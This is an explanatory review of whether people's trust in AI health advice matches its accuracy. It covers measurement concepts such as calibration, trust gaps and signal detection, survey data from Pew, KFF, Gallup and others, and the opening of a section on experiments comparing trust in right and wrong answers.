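# Does trust in AI health advice track its accuracy?

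## What it means for trust to track accuracy, and how it is measured

AI health advice is guidance on symptoms, medicines, test results or diet that a computer program gives to a member of the public. Most of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a prompt and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers study whether trust in this advice tracks its accuracy, meaning whether people trust correct answers more than incorrect ones.

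At eleven at night, a parent might tell an AI that their two-year-old has a temperature of 39.4 °C and is drinking but very sleepy. The reply might include a dose of paracetamol, some signs to watch for and a suggestion to see a doctor in the morning if the fever persists. That suggestion is a disposition, the recommended course of action for a set of symptoms, which can be anything from self-care to calling an ambulance.

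The answer may well be right, but to check it the parent would need the knowledge they went to the chatbot to get, such as which kind of sleepiness worries a paediatrician and whether the dose fits the child's weight. A wrong dose is written in the same tone as a right one. The child's recovery is weak evidence too, since most feverish children recover whether or not the advice was good. The parent could ring a nurse or look up a guideline, but then the chatbot has saved them no effort. Mostly they have to judge the answer by how it reads and by what they already believe about the tool.

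### Where the advice comes from

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's own count in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January 2026 the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, which people also use for tasks unrelated to health, such as drafting cover letters.

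Large technology companies have been launching dedicated health assistants since late 2025. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) describes five, all of which can draw on a user's medical records. Amazon's can also book an appointment, and Verily Me, from a sister company of Google, has licensed clinicians review the records. But when OpenAI tested a separate health space, over 70% of the health conversations among people with access to it took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Health questions tend to come up during other tasks, such as a question about a food allergy while planning meals.

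Some people get AI health advice without asking an AI for it, because search engines now often place a generated summary above the links. Symptom checkers, which are older, ask the user a fixed series of questions and return possible conditions and a disposition. Many contain no LLM. Researchers find them convenient because a disposition is one of a handful of categories, so it is much easier to mark right or wrong than several paragraphs of prose.

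*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, lists making a diagnosis and learning more about lab results or treatments as reasons people use these tools. Nearly all of the users surveyed called the information helpful. But helpful information isn't necessarily accurate, since a wrong answer can still help, in a sense, by ending someone's worry.

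### Trust, credibility and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), predates all of these products. They reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and found that different papers used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. They define trust as an attitude. A person trusts an agent, human or machine, when they expect it to help them reach their goals even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

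Lee and See treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude that precedes it. In their model, which they took from social psychology, beliefs about what a system can do shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. So trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The parent may fully trust advice to go to the emergency department but stay at home because there is no car. People may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on people who make decisions with AI advice.

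Stated trust is the level of trust in an answer or tool that a person reports on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with the advice, such as following, checking or ignoring it. Researchers also measure perceived credibility, which is how believable, accurate or expert an answer or its source seems to the reader. This idea comes from the study of persuasion. Lee and See trace one version to Hovland, Janis and Kelly, who in 1953 based trust in a speaker on the speaker's expertise and whether he had a motive to lie. For machines, Lee and See say trust can rest on evidence of how well the machine has performed so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do, but a parent who sees only one answer has very little evidence of any of these.

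People filling in questionnaires may not distinguish credibility from trust, even though the two are defined differently. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults a series of predictions by an AI that classifies photographs of skin lesions. For each prediction, participants used separate sliders to rate their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Putting the sliders on one screen may have encouraged similar answers, so these correlations may be unusually high. Still, a study of "credibility" and a study of "trust" may well have measured nearly the same thing.

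The gap between trust ratings and behaviour is wider, and it is hard to see because researchers often use "trust" to mean reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test whether trust is appropriate by varying how reliable the tool is and counting how often people follow it. This measures reliance, so a paper with "trust" in its title may contain no question about trust. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and they prefer to count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) directly.

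### Trust in a tool and trust in an answer

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in advice or a tool matches its actual reliability. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Undertrust is too little trust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

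Besides calibration, Lee and See describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the machine as a whole. A chatbot user needs to know how far to trust each answer. If the parent correctly believes that the chatbot gets nine in ten fever questions right, their trust in it is well calibrated overall, but that doesn't help them work out whether tonight's answer is wrong.

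Questionnaires often blur what people are being asked about their trust in. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate user trust, notes that researchers may want to measure trust in one decision, in a certain type of AI, or in AI in general. They can't simply infer one of these from another. In the research on trust between people that Lee and See reviewed, general trust had no reliable relationship with trust in a specific party.

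A single bad outcome doesn't show that someone trusted an AI tool too much, because a person who trusts a tool exactly as much as its record deserves will still sometimes follow wrong advice. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* uses a lawsuit as its example of overtrust. According to the suit, ChatGPT repeatedly told a Florida pastor that his symptoms were harmless, and he stayed at home until he ended up in intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. If that account is correct, he relied on wrong advice and it nearly killed him. The better evidence for overtrust is that, according to the suit, the people around him were urging him to go to hospital, which gave him a reason to doubt the chatbot and disregard its advice.

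Trust can match reliability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* counts trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tests questionnaires for trust in AI, uses the word "warranted" for trust that matches trustworthiness. Someone who trusts a good answer because of its neat bullet points has the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and would have trusted a bad answer formatted the same way just as much. To detect this, a study has to show people both good and bad answers with the same formatting.

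### The measures

Suppose users of a health chatbot rate their trust in it at an average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and physicians judge 80% of its answers accurate. Do the users trust it too much?

A trust rating of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%, because the two numbers are in different units. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 80%, which would match the accuracy exactly. Counting from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, puts a 4 three quarters of the way up, which would make trust slightly too low. The person who chose 4 probably had neither figure in mind and meant something like "I mostly trust it", and someone else with the same opinion might have chosen 3. To compare trust with accuracy, researchers need either separate trust ratings for right and wrong answers or a question that asks people for a probability.

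The simplest comparison is the trust gap:

trust gap = average trust in accurate advice − average trust in inaccurate advice

A gap of zero means that trust does not respond to accuracy at all. The gap comes in points on whatever scale the study used, so half a point on a five-point scale and half a point on a hundred-point slider are very different results. Cohen's d puts them on a common footing by dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average of its own group:

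d = trust gap ÷ pooled standard deviation of the ratings

By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings of right and wrong answers both follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means they overlap by about 92%.

Ratings also depend on how generous a person is in general, and for this psychologists have a set of tools called signal detection theory. They first used it in experiments on perception, where a listener has to say whether there was a faint tone in the noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from an AI. An accurate answer plays the part of the tone, and accepting the answer plays the part of saying "yes, I heard it". Let H be the share of accurate answers that a person accepts, and F the share of inaccurate answers that they accept. Then:

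sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leniency: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1, and a share of 5% gives −1.64. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which H is 93.32% and F is 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. (Despite the similar symbols, d′ and Cohen's d are different quantities. Cohen's d compares the ratings themselves, while d′ comes from the two acceptance rates.)

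The formulas assume that each answer seems more or less convincing to the reader, who accepts any answer that passes some threshold. The value of d′ is how much more convincing accurate answers seem, on average, than inaccurate ones, and it is zero when the reader cannot tell them apart at all. The value of c gives the position of the threshold. A negative c means a low threshold, and so a lenient reader, while a positive c means a sceptical one.

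Stanislaw and Todorov explain that subtracting F from H mixes a reader's ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones with their general willingness to accept answers. For example, two readers can both have a d′ of 1. One has a neutral threshold and accepts 69% of accurate answers and 31% of inaccurate ones, a difference of 38 points. The other is very lenient (c = −1) and accepts 93% and 69%, a difference of 24 points. Judged by the differences alone, the lenient reader would seem worse at spotting errors, although the two are equally good at it. Something similar can happen to the trust gap when people rate nearly everything 4 or 5 and leave themselves no room at the top of the scale.

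People who readily trust automation may still be good at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while the rest noticed 18.7%. This is only one result, and it did not involve health, but it is a good reason to measure leniency and sensitivity separately.

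d′ is independent of leniency only if the convincingness of accurate and inaccurate answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal width "particularly suspect". The formulas also break down when someone accepts every accurate answer or no inaccurate one, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. This happens often when each person sees only a few answers. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total number of answers, separately for accurate and inaccurate answers, before calculating the shares.

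If people rate answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, researchers don't have to choose a single cut-off. They can plot H against F using each point on the rating scale as the cut-off, then measure the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen accurate answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every accurate answer was rated higher than every inaccurate one.

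The last measure needs users who state probabilities. The researcher asks "How likely is it that this answer is correct?", puts together all the answers that received the same probability p, and works out what share of them was in fact correct:

observed accuracy at p = correct answers given probability p ÷ all answers given probability p

A calibration curve plots this observed accuracy against p. For a perfectly calibrated person, the points lie on the diagonal: 70% of the answers they called 70% likely to be right were right. Points below the diagonal show overtrust, and points above it show undertrust. Trust is therefore too high when p exceeds the observed accuracy, a comparison that the 4 out of 5 rating doesn't allow.

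### A hundred answers and two users

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Ruth and Owen each read a chatbot's answers to 100 health questions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Both accept 75 answers and reject 25. To keep the arithmetic simple, they give every answer they accept a trust rating of 5 and every answer they reject a 1.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
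| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 3 |
| Average trust, all answers | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average trust, right answers | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Average trust, wrong answers | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Trust gap | 0 | 3.0 |
| Cohen's d | 0 | 2.4 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 2.3 |
| Leniency, c | −0.67 | −0.12 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 65 | 89 |

Ruth accepts 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so her trust doesn't track accuracy, while Owen rejects 17 of the 20 wrong answers. A survey that measured only overall trust would show no difference between them.

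The calibration curve does not expose Ruth either, which I find the most instructive part of the example.

Suppose Ruth and Owen learn their own track records and then state how likely each answer is to be correct. Of the 75 answers Ruth accepted, 60 were right, and of the 25 she rejected, 20 were right. Both rates are 80%, so she should call every answer 80% likely to be correct. Her calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. Owen should say 96% for the answers he accepted (72 of 75 were right) and 32% for those he rejected (8 of 25). His two points also lie on the diagonal, and his average is also 80%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Owen's probabilities separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, which Lee and See call resolution.

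The bottom row of the table counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected. With p for the share of the tool's answers that are right, the formula is:

share of good decisions = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Someone who accepts everything without reading it scores 80 here, well ahead of Ruth. She has no ability to pick out the errors, so each rejection is four times as likely to throw away a right answer as a wrong one. Berger and colleagues find the same pattern in their model: when the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice improves results, even for people who discriminate poorly. In one of their datasets people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, and they would have done better just by deferring more often. (In this model the person already has an opinion, and H and F cover the cases where the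 AI contradicts it. A parent with no idea what to do has no such opinion to defend.)

For health advice, though, a count of good decisions is too crude. A parent who rejects a correct "wait until morning" spends a tiring night in a waiting room, but if they accept an incorrect one, the child may get much sicker. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, it can make sense to be sceptical of reassurance and lenient towards advice to seek care, so no single value of c is right for both.

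### Choices that change the result

Deciding which of the 100 answers are right requires a reference standard, which usually comes from physicians or guidelines. Physicians disagree with one another, and they may grade more than whether an answer is true. For example, the physician-written rubrics that OpenAI uses to test its models also cover communication and completeness, so an answer can lose marks without containing a false sentence.

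Errors in the standard make users look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are. Suppose the physicians mislabel a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. The answers they label wrong then include 18 that are wrong and 8 that are right, and Owen still accepts most of those 8. His measured d′ drops from 2.3 to about 1.5, though his judgments have not changed.

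Measuring calibration also requires choosing a benchmark to compare trust with. Ventura and colleagues used several, including a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy on the cases each person saw and its recall, the share of melanomas it caught. Trust ratings for single cases matched accuracy in all five experimental groups. Scores on the general trust questionnaire matched recall in four of the five groups, but accuracy in only one. The same people could therefore count as well calibrated or not, depending on the benchmark, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that some of the matches are due to chance.

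Researchers must also choose between natural errors, which the tool made by itself, and planted ones, which they write into a correct answer. With planted errors, two versions of an answer can differ only in the dose of a medicine, so any difference in trust comes from the dose and not from length or tone. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a chatbot really makes. Natural errors are the ones people encounter in practice, and they may come with other cues, such as a vaguer paragraph or a missing caveat, that a reader can pick up on without knowing any medicine. They are also rare when the tool is good, so a study needs a lot of answers to collect enough of them.

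For this reason many designs raise the share of wrong answers, often to half. In principle d′ does not depend on that share, but the number of good decisions does. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the user who accepts everything makes 50 good decisions instead of 80, while Owen makes between 87 and 88 instead of 89. People may also become warier once they notice how many errors there are, in which case their leniency in the study differs from their leniency at home.

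Finally, studies differ in whether each participant sees one answer or many. When each sees only one, researchers compare a group that read something accurate with a group that read something inaccurate. This is close to the situation of the parent at eleven at night, who has no second, worse answer to compare with the first. Researchers can then measure the trust gap between the groups, but not d′ for any individual. Showing each person many answers lets researchers measure individual sensitivity, but the contrast between answers may teach people what to look for, and being asked to judge a long series strongly suggests that some are wrong. Such studies therefore probably overstate the trust gap.

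The choice of answers also matters when each person sees only a handful. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far a person's case ratings lay from the benchmarks, while the introductory information, the experimental treatment, added about 3%. But the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so much of the 31% seems to have arisen because the benchmarks differed between sets while people's trust stayed about the same. Ventura and colleagues interpret the 31% as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were, which may also be part of the explanation.

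## What people say about AI health tools, and how accurate the tools are

Roughly a third of American adults use AI tools for health advice. When polls asked these users how reliable they think the advice is, the share with a favourable opinion was 18%, 33% or 69%, depending on the poll. Most of the difference comes from how the questions were worded and who answered them.

### How many people use the tools

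KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. It found that 32% of all adults had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% doing so for physical health and 16% for mental health. Many more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%).

In May 2026, KFF (2026) polled another 2,480 adults and found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Taken literally, the two polls imply that nine in ten people who use these tools in a given year use them every month. That seems too high, and people probably answer the two questions differently.

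Two polls from the autumn of 2025 show how much question wording affects estimates of AI use for health information. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults from late October, in which 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes and another 18% did so rarely, for a total of 40%. Gallup began surveying more than 5,500 adults the day after Pew's survey ended, and found that only 25% had used AI for health information, according to Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. People who rarely use chatbots for this might well have answered "no" to Gallup.

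In June 2026, Pew asked adults about eight specific reasons for using chatbots for health, and 34% gave at least one, Yam reports. Comparing this figure with the earlier 22% or the 40% reveals little about whether use grew or fell, because the questions were too different.

A percentage can also refer to all adults or only to users. In the same June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of chatbot users had tried to find out what was causing their symptoms. That is 25% of all adults, because only about half of adults use chatbots.

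All of these figures probably leave out some people who read AI summaries in search results but don't think of that as using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 American adults in April 2025. Among those who search for health information online, 65% had seen an AI-generated response above the links.

### How accurate people think the answers are

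In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 18% of the people who get health information from chatbots called it extremely or very accurate, while 23% called it not too or not at all accurate (*Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information*, 2026). Most of the others chose "somewhat accurate".

Pew asked this question only of people who use chatbots for health at least rarely, who make up about 40% of adults. Those who rate the information highly are therefore about 7% of all adults. The other 93% do not necessarily think poorly of it, because most of them were not asked. If "somewhat accurate" counts as a favourable answer, about three quarters of users have a favourable opinion.

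KFF's figure is much higher. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 69% trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. The sample included 407 of these users, so the margin of error is plus or minus 6 points. Among adults who had not used AI for this purpose, 18% trusted it, which matches Pew's figure only by coincidence.

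West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* gives the full wording of Gallup's question, which begins "How much do you trust or distrust the accuracy of health information and advice". Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 33% chose "neither trust nor distrust" and 34% distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly.

In Annenberg's survey, 63% called AI-generated health information "somewhat" (55%) or "very" (8%) reliable. Annenberg describes them in one place as Americans and in another as people who search for health information online, so it is unclear which group the 63% refers to.

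King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a British survey of 2,093 adults that the polling company Focaldata carried out in March 2026 (sample size from Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*). Among those who had used AI for health advice, 59% said it had been good for their physical health and 53% for their mental health, according to Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor*. But among all respondents, 42% thought chatbots were bad for the wider public's mental health, while 31% thought they were good for it.

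*Digital Consumer Trends*, from the consultancy Deloitte, found that about a quarter of UK adults who use generative AI had asked it for health advice. Of that quarter, 38% believed the information it produces is always factually accurate.

| Poll | Who answered | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | People who get health information from chatbots, even rarely | Extremely or very accurate | 18% |
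| Raynes and Maese, October to December 2025 | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Trust its accuracy | 33% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust it a great deal or a fair amount | 69% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who did not | Trust it a great deal or a fair amount | 18% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, April 2025 | Adults, or those who search online for health information | Very or somewhat reliable | 63% |
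| Deloitte, UK | Generative AI users who have asked it for health advice | Always factually accurate | 38% |

The American polls agree more closely than their headline figures do. Few people chose the most favourable answer, with 8% saying "very reliable" in the Annenberg survey and 4% saying "strongly trust" in Gallup's. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. Most users seem to have a mildly favourable opinion of the tools, so the headline percentage is high or low depending on whether the pollster includes the mild answers.

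Deloitte's question differs from the others because we can check the answer without knowing exactly how accurate the tools are. People who sincerely believe a chatbot is always right trust it too much, because every chatbot makes mistakes. Some of the 38% may have meant only that they had never noticed a mistake, but their answer is still the clearest sign of overtrust in any of these polls.

Users rate chatbots well below doctors. In Pew's October survey, 65% of people who get health information from health care providers called that information highly accurate. The share was 48% for major health websites such as WebMD and 7% for social media, the lowest of any source.

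People who use AI for health more often also rate it more highly. Pew found that 45% of those who often get health information from chatbots rate it highly accurate, against 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. KFF's gap between users and non-users, 69% against 18%, is in the same direction. Experience may teach people to trust the tools, or the gap could arise because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it. Some of those who got a bad answer will also have stopped asking, and they now count as non-users or occasional users. A poll taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, and none of them requires the answers to be accurate.

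### What users say they do with the advice

Most of these polls ask about opinions, but Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, also asked what people did with the information. In May 2024 they recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 297. Participants came from several countries, most often the United States and the United Kingdom. They said which online sources they had used for health information in the past year, rated each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness, and said whether they had cross-checked or followed the information.

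The median ratings for trustworthiness and accuracy were both 4 out of 5 for every kind of source, from search engines to social media. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's survey, in which users were nearly seven times as likely to call health websites highly accurate as social media. Part of the reason may be that medians on a five-point scale can hide large differences. If 55% of people choose 4, the median is 4 whether the rest choose 2 or 5.

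What people did varied more:

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Only 63 people had used a chatbot for health, so the percentages in the bottom row represent 30 people who followed the advice and 12 who checked it. Even in a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 36% to 61% for the 48.4% figure and about 11% to 31% for the 19.4% figure. The first interval includes the figures for social media and forums, and its upper end is only two points below the figure for search engines. The 63 people were also paid online workers rather than a random sample, and Yun and Bickmore describe these workers as more comfortable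 with technology than most people.

Yun and Bickmore take the two low rates as a sign that people were more cautious with chatbots. This makes sense for the 48.4%, since not following advice can be a form of caution. But cautious people would check more, and chatbot users checked less than users of search engines, websites or social media.

Both numbers may have more ordinary explanations. The survey asked about a whole year, so someone who searched Google every week had far more chances to follow or check advice at least once than someone who tried a chatbot twice. A search engine also shows several sources side by side, which makes checking nearly automatic. Across all sources, participants with a more favourable attitude to AI cross-checked slightly less (a correlation of −0.13). They were also more likely to use chatbots for health (0.36), so the low rate of checking among chatbot users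 may partly reflect their attitude to AI.

The survey doesn't show whether people followed the right advice, because Yun and Bickmore did not see the answers that participants had received. The 30 people who followed a chatbot's advice may have used good judgment, been careless or been lucky.

### Why people use tools they doubt

In Gallup's survey, a third of the people who had used AI for health information within the past month distrusted its accuracy. People can use a tool they distrust because asking it a question takes little effort and commits them to nothing. Lee and See describe trust as only one of the influences on reliance, and asking a question is an even smaller step than relying on the answer.

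Convenience is a large part of the appeal. In Pew's October survey, 48% of users called chatbot health information highly convenient, while 18% called it highly accurate. When KFF asked users for their reasons, 65% said a major one was wanting quick or immediate information. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as what a health care provider would tell them.

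Many people also use the tools alongside a doctor. Among recent users surveyed by Gallup, 59% had used AI to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, though only 42% of those who used it for mental health saw a mental health professional. A patient who wants to know what to ask at an appointment can put up with some errors, because the doctor has a chance to correct them.

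Some people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor or can't get an appointment. In KFF's survey, 19% of users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using AI. Another major reason, cited by 18% of users and 38% of those under 30, was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Someone who trusts a chatbot only a little may still use it if the alternative is no advice.

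People can also have a poor opinion of the tools' accuracy and still find them useful. When Pew asked in June 2026 "how helpful is the health and medical information you get" from chatbots, 47% of users said it was extremely or very helpful and another 48% said it was somewhat helpful.

The more worrying case is someone who acts on advice they doubt. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese suggest that many people are making health decisions without full confidence in the information. They may be, but these percentages can't show it, because the 14% who skipped a visit could all belong to the 33% who trust the tools. (Raynes and Maese also project the 14% to about 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that only a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health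 information. Fourteen percent of a quarter is 3.5% of adults, or roughly 9 million people.)

The polls also don't show how many of the skipped visits were needed. Skipping a visit saved time and money if the chatbot was right that a cold would pass, but was dangerous if it missed a case of pneumonia. Gallup's survey has no direct measure of errors, though 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't recognise, and may include advice that was safe.

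### How often the tools are right

Published results on accuracy vary even more than the polls. Yun and Bickmore cite evaluations, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots' accuracy on medical questions was as low as 4%, though they add that it was improving. A 2026 audit of five chatbots found about half of their answers problematic. Each of these figures comes from one way of choosing questions and marking answers, so comparing one with a poll is not enough to show that people trust the tools too much.

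Consider the choice of questions. The evaluations that Yun and Bickmore cite covered subjects as different as sleep apnoea, children's urology, weight-loss surgery, myths about vaccines and the concerns of people with dementia. A chatbot may do well on one of these and badly on another, and then its overall accuracy depends on the mixture:

overall accuracy = sum over question types of (share of questions × accuracy on that type)

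Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of routine questions right but only 60% of questions about emergencies. If 2% of the questions people ask it concern emergencies, its accuracy in ordinary use is about 94%. A researcher studying dangerous mistakes might reasonably make half of the test questions emergencies, and would then measure an accuracy of 77.5%. Both figures are correct, but the 60% accuracy on emergencies is more relevant to a user with chest pain.

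The shares in this formula are hard to fill in because nobody outside the companies has a full record of what people ask. Gallup's survey gives a rough idea. Among recent users, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms, and 46% about the side effects of medicines. These figures are shares of people, not of questions, and they don't measure how hard the questions were.

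A chatbot's measured accuracy also depends on whether reviewers mark whole answers or individual statements. If an answer contains ten factual statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, then 97% of statements are correct but only 74% of answers are free of error (0.97 to the power of 10). So when reviewers rate half of a chatbot's answers as problematic, fewer than half of its statements may be false.

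In 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health's advice about how urgently patients need care. Such advice is easy to mark as right or wrong, but a single accuracy figure combines needless trips to hospital with missed emergencies, so two tools with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how many dangerous mistakes they make. Urgency is also separate from diagnosis, since a tool can fail to name an illness and still correctly send the patient to hospital. Fraser and colleagues, cited by Yun and Bickmore, assessed both when they compared ChatGPT, two symptom checkers and physicians on data from emergency patients.

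Another difficulty is that tests usually give the chatbot a clear description of the case, whereas a worried parent may forget to mention a crucial symptom. People then get less accurate advice than the chatbot gives in tests, which is why the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues had members of the public talk to the chatbots themselves.

A test measures one version of a model, while a poll covers a whole category of products. Pew's question about use, for example, mentions "ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and each of these products has used a series of models. Two people who told Pew that chatbots are "somewhat accurate" may have used models of very different quality. Most respondents probably couldn't say which version they had used.

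None of these pollsters asked people how likely an answer was to be correct, so researchers couldn't compare the poll results directly with even a perfect accuracy figure.

### Opinions formed on older models

People's opinions of chatbots are based partly on answers they got in the past, and some of these opinions were already old when they were published. Pew published its 18% figure in April 2026 from a survey done in October 2025, and some respondents may have last asked a chatbot about their health a year before the survey. Yun and Bickmore's participants answered in May 2024. Some said they used Gemini and others said Bard, Google's name for Gemini until that February.

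Models have improved a lot since then, so older opinions of them are probably too low for some tasks. One likely example is explaining a lab result or a doctor's diagnosis, because the user can paste in the text, which gives the model most of the information it needs. Someone who got a poor explanation in 2024 and gave up may still tell pollsters that chatbots are unreliable. If many of KFF's non-users are like this, their 18% partly reflects products that no longer exist.

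People's opinions of AI health tools may be too high for other tasks, even if the models have improved at those too. A user who has had twenty good explanations of blood tests has reason to trust the twenty-first, but those explanations are weak evidence about whether the same chatbot can tell when a headache is an emergency. That judgment depends on details the user may not know to mention, and mistakes there do much more harm. The polls can't detect this kind of overtrust because respondents give one rating for health information in general, a measure of trust with almost no specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

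KFF came closest to asking whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it measured their confidence that they can, and only experiments can test whether they actually can. In its 2024 poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell what is true from what is false in information from AI chatbots. In May 2026, 56% were confident that they could do so for health information from chatbots, as were 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 question was not limited to health. Pew's respondents were less sure of themselves in October 2025, when half said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information from any source is accurate.

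## Trust in right and wrong answers read on the page

Three experiments compared people's trust in right and wrong written answers, with very different results. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found a gap so small that chance could explain it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a gap of about two points on a seven-point scale. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found almost no gap until they told people whether the answer was right, and then a very large one.

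| Experiment | What people rated | Right answers | Wrong answers | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Trust in the answer, 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 0.21 |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Willingness to follow the advice, 1 to 7 | 5.13 | 3.06 | 1.35 |
| Warren and colleagues, before the truth came out | Accuracy of the answer, 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.63 | 0.16 |
| The same | Trust in the chatbot's answers, 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.08 |
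| The same, after the truth came out | Trust in the chatbot's answers, 1 to 5 | – | – | 1.94 |

The first two values of d are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. "Wrong" also means something different in each row, and the difference is important.

### Good and doubtful answers from GPT-3

Shekar and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine website, along with a doctor's reply to each. They had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, answer the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers. By these grades, 84 answers were of high accuracy and 66 of low accuracy. The researchers picked 30 from each group, added 30 of the doctors' replies, and showed each participant ten of these 90 responses, chosen at random.

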